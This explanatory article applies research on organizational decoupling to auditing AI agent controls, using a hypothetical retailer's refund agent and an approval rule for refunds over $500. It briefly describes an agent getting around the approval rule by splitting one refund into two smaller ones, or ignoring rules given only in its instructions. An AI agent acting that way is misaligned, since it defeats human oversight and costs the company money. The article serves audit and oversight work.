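# How to Tell Whether AI Agent Controls Work or Exist Only on Paper

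## Why organizations adopt rules they do not follow

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a database, with little human direction at each step. Organizations that use agents usually adopt agent controls, which are the rules, permission limits, approval steps, logs and stop mechanisms meant to restrict what agents do.

Some AI agent controls exist mainly on paper. The organization can produce a policy and perhaps a committee, but the agent does what it would have done without them. Auditors and regulators have to distinguish these controls from ones that change how agents behave, usually from outside and with limited time. Sociologists have studied the same problem in schools, hospitals and companies since the 1970s. They use the term *decoupling* for a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure and what it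 does or achieves.

Agent controls come in roughly four kinds:

- **Written instructions** are text that the agent receives along with its task, for example a line telling it never to refund the same order twice. The agent may well comply, but nothing outside it steps in if it does not.
- **Permission limits** sit in the surrounding software, which refuses an action whatever the agent attempts. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete a record.
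- **Human approval** holds an action back until a person has agreed to it.
- **Logs with stop mechanisms** record what the agent did and let someone halt it. They are worth something only if somebody reads the logs and is willing to press stop.

A hypothetical retailer's customer-service agent pays 100,000 refunds a month. Company policy requires a person to approve each of the 2,000 that exceed $500, and the agent pays the rest without human involvement. An auditor can learn from the policy that the retailer has adopted an approval rule, but not whether the agent has ever held a large refund for approval.

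### Meyer and Rowan's argument

According to the most influential explanation in sociology, a company can write a rule and then not follow it without being lazy or deceitful.

Until the 1970s, most theories of organizations held that formal structure (the organization chart, job titles, and written policies and procedures) had spread because it was the best way to coordinate complicated work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) pointed out that field research kept contradicting this. Staff often broke the rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspection was frequently too vague to coordinate anything. If formal structure does so little to govern daily work, coordination cannot be the only reason organizations have so much of it.

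Meyer and Rowan's explanation starts with what outsiders expect. People in any modern society share ideas about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department, a safety program and qualified accountants. Laws, courts, insurers, schools and public opinion all reinforce these ideas. Meyer and Rowan called them myths, meaning that people take the value of such structures for granted without checking the results. An organization that adopts the accepted structures gains legitimacy, which brings money, customers and protection from blame. One that leaves them out looks negligent, even if it works well. In one of their examples, a building needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, and in the extreme to avoid closure by the state, whether or not anyone enforces them. In another, an economic forecast that nobody in the company reads or believes still reassures investors,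 and if the plan fails, managers can point to the forecast as proof that they acted prudently.

A human-approval policy for an AI agent can be useful in the same way. When a customer, an insurer or a regulator asks whether a person checks large payments, the retailer hands over the policy.

The next step in the argument is that accepted structures get in the way of work because they are too general to fit every case. A government curriculum may not suit a particular class, and a bus company must serve its required routes even when the buses are empty. The structures also conflict with one another because they come from different parts of society. The refund rule could easily cause both problems. A customer with a broken $900 refrigerator might have to wait until a reviewer comes in on Monday, even though the retailer has promised all its customers same-day refunds.

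Meyer and Rowan describe four unattractive options for an organization in this position. It can refuse the accepted structure and lose the support that comes with it. It can follow the rule rigidly and cut itself off from outside demands, which harms its dealings with the outside world. It can admit openly that the rule does not fit the work, which destroys the legitimacy the rule was meant to provide. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present arrangement is inadequate.

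Decoupling avoids these problems. The organization keeps the rule but does the work in whatever way the work requires. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look into the details. The organization keeps its goals vague and defines them by category instead of by result: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients. Schools produce students, not learning." Performance data go uncollected or unseen. Organizations in the same industry therefore look much alike on paper but differ widely in what they do.

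When an organization's work does not follow its rules, close inspection would expose the gap, so the organization keeps inspection to a minimum or turns it into a ritual. Outsiders often go along with this. Meyer and Rowan observed that accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because relying on categories gives them more stability and certainty than checking. A later theoretical paper, *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game*, argues that policymakers often promote a practice while silently expecting organizations to adopt it only for show. If that is right even some of the time, an auditor cannot assume that whoever demanded a control wanted it to work.

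None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence people show in a decoupled organization is "in no way fraudulent". Employees assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs, and they fix problems behind the scenes so that things do work. An auditor who looks for dishonest managers may find none, and an honest manager's assurance that a control works is weak evidence that it does.

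The pressures that lead organizations to adopt rules they do not follow should carry over to AI agents with little change, because they act on the people who buy, configure and supervise the agents. The informal corrections that employees make may not carry over. A refund clerk who ignores the approval form may still balk at refunding $4,000 for a toaster. When an agent takes the clerk's place, that check may disappear, and whether anything replaces it depends on how the agent was built and instructed. A decoupled rule could therefore be more dangerous around an agent than around the employees Meyer and Rowan had in mind. However, software can block every unapproved payment, which a memo to employees cannot do, so an organization that wants to tie its rules closely to what happens in practice can do so more easily than before.

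The 1977 paper presents a theory with six propositions and many illustrations but no systematic data. It takes no position on whether decoupled organizations perform worse overall. Its claim about why structures spread has held up. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) points to ample later evidence that organizations adopt rational-looking tools to gain legitimacy. But an organization can adopt a rule to please outsiders and then enforce it strictly, so this motive does not show that a particular control goes unenforced.

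In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) attributed the similarity of organizations in the same field to three pressures. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy, as when a law or a powerful customer demands a policy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what works copy what others have done. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members bring the same training and standards to every employer. DiMaggio and Powell found it paradoxical that managers who rationally try to change their organizations end up making them more alike. A company drafting its first agent policy may well face all three pressures at once, with a regulator asking for human oversight, competitors' published frameworks to borrow from, and a compliance officer who knows the standard template. None of these pressures depends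 on whether the copied control works, so a policy's similarity to others is not evidence that it works.

### The policy-practice gap and the means-ends gap

For decades, researchers mostly used "decoupling" to mean that an organization had a policy and did not carry it out. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this usage obscured a different failure, in which an organization carries out its policy faithfully but does not achieve the policy's purpose. They considered this second failure more common and more consequential.

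The *policy-practice gap* is decoupling in which an organization adopts a rule but does not follow it. At the retailer, large refunds go out without approval. The *means-ends gap* is decoupling in which an organization follows a rule that does not achieve its purpose. In this case, a person approves every large refund, but the retailer still loses as much money to wrongful refunds as before.

The literature is slightly ambiguous about what counts as the "end". Bromley and colleagues give recycling, employee diversity efforts and charitable donations as examples. A company may run these programs well even if it is doubtful that they contribute to its main goals. Other writers measure a policy against its own goal. The second reading is the useful one for agent controls, because the auditor wants to know whether the approval rule prevents wrongful refunds, not whether it increases the retailer's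 profits.

The study by Bromley and colleagues also shows that organizations can use the same label for very different practices. They interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning, which many funders require. Of the 200, 93 had a plan or were writing their first. The documents that directors called strategic plans varied widely, and so did their use. Some organizations had come to believe fervently in planning, while others struggled or failed to put their plans into practice. These differences would not have appeared in a survey whose only question was whether an organization had a strategic plan.

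What happens when an organization keeps monitoring and evaluating activities whose link to results is opaque? Bromley and Powell drew three consequences:

1. Internal structures become increasingly complex.
2. The organization stays in a state of perpetual reform.
3. Resources often drain away from its core goals.

The retailer could easily do the same. If nobody can tell whether the approval step reduces wrongful refunds, the company might add a second reviewer, then a dashboard, then an oversight committee, and reorganize the committee the following year. Each addition would take real work, so an auditor who measured effort would be impressed, even if wrongful refunds had not fallen.

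A gap between policy and practice can also turn into a gap between means and ends, where an organization follows its policy but misses the goal. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022) reviewed the research on both gaps in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* and described how this usually happens. As outsiders monitor more closely, organizations put more effort into implementing policies they first adopted for show, but they may still miss the goal. One of their examples is the UK police service, which introduced part-time working and saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts. They consider the policy-practice gap less likely in modern organizations because of this closer monitoring. That may be too optimistic for agent controls, a new field with little outside monitoring. But regulators should still be concerned, because pressure to prove implementation can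 lead organizations to implement controls that don't achieve their purpose.

Auditors make a related distinction between *design effectiveness*, which is whether a control would achieve its aim if it operated as described, and *operating effectiveness*, which is whether it did operate as described throughout a period. If the retailer's agent can avoid the approval rule by settling a $900 claim as two refunds of $450, the rule has a design flaw, even if it operates exactly as described. If the design is sound but an engineer switched the approval check off for nine days during a holiday sale and forgot to tell anyone, the rule failed in operation, even though it worked for the rest of the quarter.

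A means-ends gap roughly corresponds to a failure of design, and a policy-practice gap to a failure of operation, but one control can fail in both ways. If a payment rule exists only in an agent's instructions, the agent may not follow it, which is a failure of operation. Relying on instructions alone was also a poor design if nobody can reverse the payment. An auditor can judge much of a design in an afternoon by reading how the control works, but needs records or tests from a given period to judge how it operated during that period.

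### Evidence of decoupling in AI governance

Researchers have found decoupling in how companies govern AI. Most of this research is about "responsible AI", the industry's term for efforts to make AI systems fair, transparent, private and safe.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The interviewees said that policies, practices and outcomes did not match. Colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff generally lacked the authority to require changes before a product launched. They relied on persuasion instead. One of them very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered product teams help in making "a better product".

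Ali and colleagues identified three barriers. First, companies tended to put launch dates ahead of any review that threatened a delay, and teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model. Second, companies rewarded measurable results, and ethical benefits were hard to measure. One doctoral student, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, had to find evidence that leaving harmful activity unthrottled would cost more money than throttling it. He never saw such concrete evidence. Third, constant reorganization broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on; the same intern had three bosses in three months.

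Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because the company was well managed and such issues rarely surfaced. But academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. His answer is a clear example of Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

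This evidence shows how decoupling works but not how common it is. The study had only 25 interviews, and ethics staff are the people most likely to notice a gap and resent it. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. A small minority of interviewees described a stronger process, in which a mandatory impact assessment early in development sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval. Ali and colleagues call AI ethics a prime candidate for the means-ends gap, but much of what they report, such as reviews that a product team could skip, looks more like failure to carry out a policy.

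In *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, Horneber (2025) reviewed earlier research and concluded that both gaps help explain why responsible AI so often falls short in practice. He gave practitioners a key role, with some pushing implementation forward and others holding it back. The paper interprets existing studies and adds no new observations.

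The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026), which synthesized 161 empirical studies of practitioners, the latest from August 2025. Earlier studies often described a wide gap between corporate principles and the daily work of technical teams, while more recent ones report mandatory checklists, internal audits, oversight boards and dedicated staff. But more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners in several studies feared that their processes were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, and Deng and colleagues warn that symbolic compliance may already be emerging.

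The growth in checklists and boards could equally mean that companies are taking the work more seriously or that they are doing what Meyer and Rowan would expect of any organization that comes under outside pressure to adopt a new structure. It is hard to tell which from the 161 studies, because nearly all their evidence on whether AI rules change practice comes from asking people about it. Researchers relied mainly on interviews in 106 of the studies, and used surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work, and only two used controlled experiments.

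All of this research concerns AI governance in general, and there are few direct studies of controls on agents. Deng and colleagues found that even generative AI is substantially under-studied, since most papers deal with older predictive systems, and they left open whether findings about documentation and accountability carry over. The barriers that Ali and colleagues found probably apply to agents too, because they concern managers, deadlines and budgets. A team under pressure to launch a refund agent has the same reasons to skip a review as a team launching a recommendation system. There is not yet enough published evidence to estimate how often agent controls exist only on paper.

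### Two versions of the refund rule

*Ceremonial adoption* means adopting a structure for the approval it brings, without letting it constrain the work. A *substantive control* makes a measurable difference to behavior. The retailer's rule could be ceremonial or substantive, and the policy document would read the same in both cases.

In the ceremonial version, the retailer publishes the policy, names an executive as its owner and tells the agent in its instructions that refunds above $500 need human approval. But the payment software accepts any amount the agent submits. The agent sends many large refunds to a supervisor's queue and pays others directly, and nobody counts how many. The supervisor has other duties and approves the whole queue at the end of the day without opening the orders. If a regulator asks, the retailer can truthfully say that it has a human-approval policy and that a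 supervisor approves refunds daily.

In the substantive version, the payment software rejects any refund above $500 that lacks a named reviewer's approval. The reviewer sees the order, the customer's history and the agent's stated reason, and can refuse the refund without having to justify the delay to a sales manager. In a month with 21 working days, 2,000 refunds come to about 95 a day, and reviewing them at five minutes each is a full-time job for one person. Some customers also wait longer, and a few complain. The ceremonial version appeals to organizations in good part because it avoids nearly all of that expense.

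The salary and the delays still do not prove that the control is substantive. A conscientious reviewer might approve all 2,000 refunds because the agent proposed no wrongful ones, or because all the wrongful ones were among the 98,000 that no one reviews. The test is to compare the refunds that were paid with those the agent would have paid without the rule.

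## Where to expect empty adoption

Finding out whether a control is substantive is slow. A company with a dozen agents might have a hundred controls on them, and an auditor with two weeks might test ten. Research on firms suggests that decoupling is much more likely in some places than in others, so picking the ten at random probably doesn't make sense.

The most useful studies compare organizations that all adopted the same policy to see which of them followed through. Nearly all of this work concerns pollution, share purchases and corporate responsibility programs. It can help an auditor decide where to look first, but the auditor still has to check whether the controls work.

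### Commitments made under threat

The strongest evidence comes from air pollution regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to regulate themselves under the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that agree to monitor their own compliance systematically and report the violations they find. Outsiders can see that a facility has joined, but they can't easily see whether it is doing the monitoring.

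Short and Toffel compared the facilities that joined with matched controls, meaning similar facilities that had made no such commitment. Their measure of success was an inspection in which regulators found no violations. They found that:

- Facilities that committed without a direct threat of sanctions were more likely than their controls to have a clean inspection.
- Facilities that committed while under heavy inspection were also more likely to have one.
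- Facilities that committed under a direct threat showed no detectable gain.
- Facilities with poor compliance records improved more slowly than their controls after committing.

Studies with a yes-or-no outcome, such as a clean inspection, often report odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. If, for example, 80 of every 100 inspections are clean at the control facilities, the odds there are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 3 would then mean odds of 12 to 1 at the committed facilities, or about 92 clean inspections in 100. Violations would turn up in about 8 inspections instead of 20, a large improvement, but clean inspections would not be anywhere near three times as common.

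Heavy inspection and direct threats both put pressure on a facility, but only heavy inspection went with real improvement. Short and Toffel think explicit threats can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply, while steady surveillance supports it. The results also fit a simpler explanation. A facility that has just received a threat can make it go away by signing something, whereas a facility that expects another inspector in a few months gains little from a promise it doesn't keep.

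Researchers can match facilities only on characteristics they can observe, such as industry or past violations. If one of two similar refineries hires a plant manager who cares about emissions, she might both sign the commitment and replace the leaking valves. In a matched comparison, the commitment would then appear to cause an improvement that would have happened anyway. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make every refinery sign, but less so for an auditor, who only needs to know that voluntary commitments tend to go with better compliance. The lack of improvement at facilities that signed under threat is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a study can miss a real effect, and regulators may threaten the facilities that are hardest to improve.

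The outcome measure could also be misleading, because an inspector who trusts a self-regulating facility might look less closely. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, an earlier working paper by the same pair, Toffel and Short (2008), gives some reassurance. It used a different measure, the number of abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and found that these declined on average at facilities that committed to police themselves. The decline was clear among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of it among those with more problematic histories. Regulators gave the participants with clean records what Toffel and Short call an "inspection holiday", but did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the poor compliers.

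It helps to ask when the organization adopted an agent control and what was happening at the time. A rule that engineers wrote because they were worried about their own agent deserves more initial trust than one that appeared days after a regulator's letter. A new agent policy is also a good candidate for early testing if the company has repeatedly broken its own rules on customer data or payments. The finding on heavy inspection is harder to apply, because few companies that run agents are likely to face anything like routine Clean Air Act inspections. An internal team that regularly checks the agent might have a similar effect, but that is a guess.

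### Controls that cost little to adopt

Toffel and Short draw on the economics of signaling to explain when a commitment tells outsiders something about a company. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if the bad ones can't easily send it, and most self-regulation is too easy to qualify. One of their examples is WasteWise, a federal waste-reduction program that told prospective members, "The amount of time and money you invest is up to you!" A company could join by filling in a short online form and then do nothing. Another program, Performance Track, gave its members flags, posters and press-release templates whatever results they achieved. By making participation easy, the agencies removed most of its value as a signal. Toffel and Short also cite a meta-analysis of voluntary environmental programs, which found that participants did no better than nonparticipants. They consider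 the Audit Policy more informative than most because reporting its own violations has a downside for a company.

Weaver, Treviño and Cochran (1999) applied a similar idea inside the firm. In *Integrated and Decoupled Corporate Social Performance*, they divided the features of corporate ethics programs by how easily a company could separate them from daily work. Codes of ethics and policy communications are easy to decouple because a company can print and circulate them without anyone changing a decision. Ethics criteria in performance appraisals are harder to decouple because every manager who writes an appraisal has to apply them. External pressure encouraged the easily decoupled features, while commitment from top management encouraged both kinds.

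Agent controls differ in the same way. A statement of AI principles or an annual training module costs little and doesn't change what the agent does. A spending limit in the payment software takes engineering time and draws complaints as soon as it blocks something. An auditor should expect more decoupling among controls of the first kind. But an expensive control can also fail to change the work. The retailer could hire a full-time refund reviewer and still let the agent pay large refunds directly.

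### Buybacks that never happened

In a stock buyback, a company buys its own shares. This gives shareholders cash that managers might otherwise have spent on projects of their own, and investors tend to welcome the announcement. Announcing a buyback program does not usually oblige the company to buy any shares, so a researcher can compare what a company said with what it bought more cleanly than is possible for most policies.

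In *Decoupling policy from practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) followed the buyback programs of large US corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when these companies were under outside pressure to adopt such programs. Some companies carried out their programs, while others decoupled policy from practice, leaving the programs largely symbolic. Decoupling was more likely where top executives had power over their boards and could resist the pressure to change. It was also more likely where powerful people in the company were more aware, through social connections or their own experience, that decoupling was possible.

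To apply the first condition to agents, an auditor should find out who can overrule the person responsible for a control. If the retailer's head of sales can tell an engineer to switch off the approval check during a busy week, and the rule's nominal owner would learn of it only from a dashboard, if at all, the rule depends on the head of sales. The second condition suggests that decoupling could spread within a company, because managers who have seen outsiders accept one unenforced policy know they might accept another. An auditor who finds one empty agent control should therefore check that team's other controls sooner.

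In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) examined a different policy, long-term incentive plans, which tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests. Using data on more than 400 corporations over ten years, they found that symbolic actions could produce significantly positive reactions from stockholders. Investors rewarded companies for adopting plans, including plans the companies did not go on to use.

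Many investors responded to the announcement even though they had money at stake and good reason to look closely. A satisfied customer or insurer is therefore poor evidence that an agent control works. The same study found that symbolic adoption deterred other, more substantive governance reforms. If this happens with agents as well, an empty control could be worse than no control, because it removes the pressure to build a real one. The auditor can ask which controls the company has cited as a reason for not doing something else. If the retailer turned down a hard limit in its payment software because "a person already approves these", it is relying heavily on that person.

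### Pretence and muddle

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) found that decoupling is often not a choice by executives, although those studies mostly treat it as one. It covered 17 multinational corporations in seven industries, all given invented names. They were grouped into pairs and threes of similar companies that differed in how well they carried out their corporate social responsibility policies. The evidence included 359 interviews, 169 with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaign groups, regulators and unions.

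On paper, the companies were almost identical. All 17 mentioned benefits to society in their mission statements, published ethical codes and at least partly followed the same international guidelines for social and environmental reporting. Sixteen had joined the UN Global Compact, whose members promise to follow a set of responsible practices. The exception, a technology company called Smart, would have ranked last if an auditor had judged the companies by their documents, but it was among the best at implementation.

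To explain the differences, Crilly and colleagues used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. They scored each company on four conditions: how easily companies in its industry could hide what they did, how far outsiders agreed on what they wanted, whether managers saw social responsibility as a business opportunity or mainly as a way to reduce risk, and how far managers agreed with one another. Two combinations led to decoupling.

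One form of empty adoption was deliberate. In three companies, called Consumption, Energetic and Miner, outsiders had trouble seeing what happened inside, and managers saw social responsibility mostly as a way to avoid risk. An Energetic executive described the attitude as "I do things well and I tell them even better." Miner's compliance executive said he would love to push safety and environmental concerns, but they were out of scope because the bottom line was strictly financial.

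The other was a muddle at Silicon, Technic and Scientific, where outsiders disagreed about what each company should do and so did its managers. Each region or business unit worked out its own answer, and some answers contradicted official policy. Headquarters was not trying to deceive anyone. Scientific's head of social responsibility said he couldn't have two sets of standards in one multinational, but the company had roughly that. The muddle arose even though all three companies were in industries where concealment was difficult.

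The two kinds of decoupling leave different traces:

| | Deliberate pretence | Uncoordinated muddle |
|---|---|---|
| Where the responsible unit sits | In communications or corporate relations, facing outward | Spread across regions, products or business units |
| What headquarters knows | That the policy is not in force | Often less than outsiders do |
| What varies | The gap between publicity and practice | Practice from one unit to the next |
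| What staff say | That the policy is good for the company's image | That people understand the policy differently |

Technic's factories in China illustrate the second row. A representative of an environmental group visited a couple of them and concluded that even headquarters lacked information about conditions there. An auditor who interviewed only head office staff would have heard sincere but mistaken answers.

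In the companies that routinely carried out their policies, the responsible unit connected different parts of the business. Nucleus had a group drawn from several functions and regions that set minimum requirements for everyone. Smart had a council that included its core business functions, and it budgeted for the programs centrally.

Other clues were less dependable. Energetic had demanding social and environmental targets and linked some salaries to social performance, but its operations had hardly changed. Edible, a food company with strong implementation, did not tie most managers' bonuses to social responsibility. So the performance appraisals that Weaver and colleagues considered hard to decouple are neither necessary nor sufficient for real implementation. Reputation was also a poor guide. In banking and food, outsiders consistently rated companies higher than a specialist rating agency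 did, and in energy and natural resources they did not, on average, distinguish good performers from bad ones.

The study is small, and the researchers had to decide what counted as high or low agreement, for example. By the method's own measure, the two combinations account for only a little over half of the decoupling in the sample. Resource, an extractive company whose managers agreed with one another and still did not implement the policy, fits neither combination. An auditor should treat pretence and muddle as two common patterns and expect to find others.

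Muddle seems especially likely with AI agents, because a team can often change an agent's instructions or connect it to a new tool without asking anyone. Suppose the retailer's German team built the $500 limit into its payment software, the British team wrote it into the agent's instructions, and the Canadian team is still on an old version with a limit of $5,000. Nobody has lied, but the global policy is accurate only in Germany. The auditor should test a few refunds in each country, because even a thorough test of Germany alone would be misleading. Staff will probably help, because they would like to know the answer too. If the signs suggest pretence instead, independence matters more than covering every country, so the auditor should not let the rule's owner choose which refunds to examine.

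### Approvals without safeguards in US federal agencies

Only one of the studies that bear on where decoupling occurs looks at AI systems. Dos Santos and Mosconi (2026), in *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, analyzed 1,757 deployments from the US government's inventory of federal AI uses, along with two public collections of AI threats and incidents. Most of the deployments reported approval by an internal review, but only a small fraction reported substantive safeguards, a pattern dos Santos and Mosconi call "governance theater".

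Systems with surface approvals were also more likely to be in operation, while systems with substantive safeguards were less likely to be. If a researcher combines the two into a single governance score, the effects partly cancel and the score appears to matter less than it does. An auditor who scores companies by counting their controls could make the same mistake.

One would expect this pattern if approval takes little effort and safeguards take much more. But the reason for it can't be determined from the inventory. Safeguards may slow projects down, as dos Santos and Mosconi suggest, or agencies may put the most safeguards on risky projects that they would have launched slowly anyway. Agencies also report their own data, so a safeguard missing from the inventory may exist but have gone unreported. And the inventory covers AI deployments in general, many of which may only sort documents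 or make predictions.

Sorting systems by risk did not solve the agencies' problem of empty adoption, so an auditor should not assume that a "high-risk" label brought stronger controls with it. Vendor-built systems posed a further difficulty because the agencies had limited access to them and limited rights to control them. Dos Santos and Mosconi treat these limits as a structural cause of governance failure.

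The vendor problem is probably worse for agents. A company that rents its refund agent from a software supplier may be unable to see the agent's instructions or find out when the supplier changes them. It can still adopt a policy about the agent, but without that information it can't check whether the agent follows the policy. Decoupling can therefore happen even if everyone at the company wants the policy to work.

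### Empty controls can become real

Decoupling can fade over time. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a policy largely for show. To run the new structure, the agency hired people who believed in it. As their numbers and influence grew, practice moved toward the policy, though the original managers had not intended this.

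Practice can also catch up with policy by accident. *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2018) describes an accounting ritual at an international aid organization. Daily work there came to match a symbolic policy, but not because of outside pressure, which is how researchers usually explain such a match. Capital, a bank among the 17 multinationals, may simply have needed more time. It adopted its policy in 2004, substantially later than the others, and had a mediocre record when Crilly and colleagues carried out their interviews, but later ratings suggested that it had improved.

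Empty adoption can also persist. *Ceremonial implementation at overseas locations*, a study based on interviews with 39 people from the overseas offices of a national development agency, found that the offices turned to ceremonial implementation when conflicting demands on them produced discrepancies. When this protected them, they were likely to do it again, and success made the arrangement more durable, though it could still break down later. The outcome may have differed from that at Tilcsik's agency because the new officials doing the work there wanted the policy to be real, while the overseas offices had found that the ceremony served them well.

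Decoupling is a lasting gap, so an auditor can't establish it from a single visit, which can show only that there is a gap today. This is a particular problem for agent controls because most of them are new. If a retailer's approval rule is three months old and only half built, the retailer may be pretending to adopt it or may be running late, and the records from the week of the visit may look the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs evidence from at least two dates. It also helps to know whether anyone has a budget and a deadline for finishing the work, and whether the people running the control would object if it were dropped.

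Whatever the company intends, money is still at risk if the agent can pay a $4,000 refund without approval today. The auditor can report that the control does not work now and leave the reason open. A good result also needs a date, because an engineer can start or stop enforcing an agent rule in an afternoon, whereas the agency Tilcsik studied needed a change of personnel.

### A rule for choosing what to test first

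The following rule is an inference from these studies. Nobody has tested it on agent controls.

First, set aside any control whose complete failure would do little harm. Then give each remaining control one point for each of these warning signs:

1. The organization adopted it in response to a specific threat or demand.
2. The organization, or the team that has to apply it, has a record of breaking similar rules.
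3. It was cheap to adopt, but following it would cost the team time or money.
4. Someone who would benefit from bypassing it can overrule its owner.
5. Neither outsiders nor the organization itself can easily see whether it works, for instance because a vendor runs the system.
6. Several units apply it, each in its own way.

The controls with the most points are the ones to test first, with ties going to the control whose failure would do more damage. Equal weights are crude, but the studies measured different things in different settings, so they give no basis for better weights.

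Suppose the retailer has four controls on its refund agent. One requires the agent to apologize before refusing a refund, and the auditor sets it aside. The second is the human-approval rule, which covers 2,000 refunds a month of more than $500 each, or at least $1 million a month in total. The retailer wrote the rule in an afternoon after its insurer threatened to withdraw coverage, and following it takes a full-time reviewer. The head of customer service, whose bonus depends on fast refunds, can order the queue cleared. A vendor runs the agent and shares no logs. The rule therefore scores four points, for signs 1, 3, 4 and 5.

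The third control forbids the agent from refunding the same order twice. Three regional teams have each written their own version into the agent's instructions, and the vendor's secrecy makes it hard to know whether the agent complies, so this control gets two points. The fourth prevents the agent from changing the bank account that receives a refund. It gets no points because the retailer's engineers asked for it and enforce it in a database that they control and can inspect.

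The auditor starts with the approval rule, then turns to duplicate refunds. With ten tests to run across the whole company, the auditor should keep one or two for controls picked at random from the bottom of the list. If the bank-account rule turns out to be the broken one, the warning signs are a poor guide at this company, and the auditor should stop relying on them.

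## What policies, certificates and audit reports can show

Before the auditor tests the approval rule, the retailer sends its refund policy, a certificate for its management system and a security audit report from the vendor that runs the agent. Reading the documents takes a morning and testing takes days, so the auditor wants to know how much they can establish without testing.

To weigh a document, compare how often companies have it when the control works with how often they have it when the control doesn't.

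### How far a certificate should move an auditor

As an invented example, suppose 200 companies have a rule that a human must approve large refunds. The rule works at 100 of them, and 95 of those hold a certificate. It fails at the other 100, but 80 of those also hold a certificate because the certifier mostly looked at paperwork.

An auditor who knows nothing else about a company should put the chance that its rule works at 50%. The rule works at 95 of the 175 companies that can produce a certificate, so seeing one should raise the auditor's estimate to about 54%.

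A missing certificate is stronger evidence than a certificate, which proves little when nearly every company can get one. Of the 25 companies without one, the rule works at only five, so the auditor's belief that it works should fall from 50% to 20%.

This applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The auditor multiplies the odds before seeing the document by the likelihood ratio, which is the first share divided by the second. Here the ratio is 95/80, or about 1.19, so even odds become 1.19 to 1. The table shows how the result depends on who can obtain the document.

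| Companies with a working control that have the document | Companies without one that have it | Belief if the document is present | Belief if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Does not arise |

Having many documents can mislead an auditor who treats each one as new evidence. Five documents as weak as the certificate would together raise a belief from 50% to about 70%, but only if they were independent. If one consultant produced all five from the same templates, the belief should stay close to 54%.

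### Clean reports from companies with weak controls

The result in the example depends mostly on the 80% figure, which may seem too cynical. Accounting research offers a partial check, because companies sometimes have to admit years later that their controls were weak.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, requires managers of public companies to report whether their controls over financial reporting are effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. The report and the opinion are both *attestations*, formal statements by management or an auditor that controls exist or work.

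In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later restated, or corrected, their published accounts. They chose cases in which the original errors could be linked to weak controls, so each company had a weakness to report at the time. Only a minority reported it, and that share declined over the years.

Suppose every company with sound controls files a clean report, and so do more than half of the companies with weak controls. If you initially see a 50% chance that a company's controls are sound, a clean report should raise your estimate to less than 67%. That is higher than 54%, but an auditor would want more evidence.

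Rice and Weber's sample may make these reports look worse than they are. Some companies may have disclosed a weakness and repaired it quickly enough to avoid a restatement, and the sample would not include them.

Rice and Weber also found that companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they were larger, needed outside capital or were clients of large audit firms. Disclosure was more likely when the auditor had put in more effort, or when the company had recently changed its management or auditor. The auditor of an agent control might therefore learn more from how many hours the work behind a report took than from the reputation of the firm that did it.

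An admitted weakness deserves more trust than a clean report. Companies have little reason to confess to problems they don't have.

Management certificates have a similar weakness. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for how companies should manage quality, environmental effects and other matters, and outside certifiers check whether companies meet them. In *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed companies in China that held certificates under ISO 9000, the quality standards. The companies chose how far to comply after certification, and their choice depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and whether they expected customers to punish them for falling short.

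In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard. The facilities varied in how well they implemented it, and those that did so well had better environmental performance than those that did so poorly. The standard seems to have been worth following, but the certificate did not show outsiders which facilities were following it.

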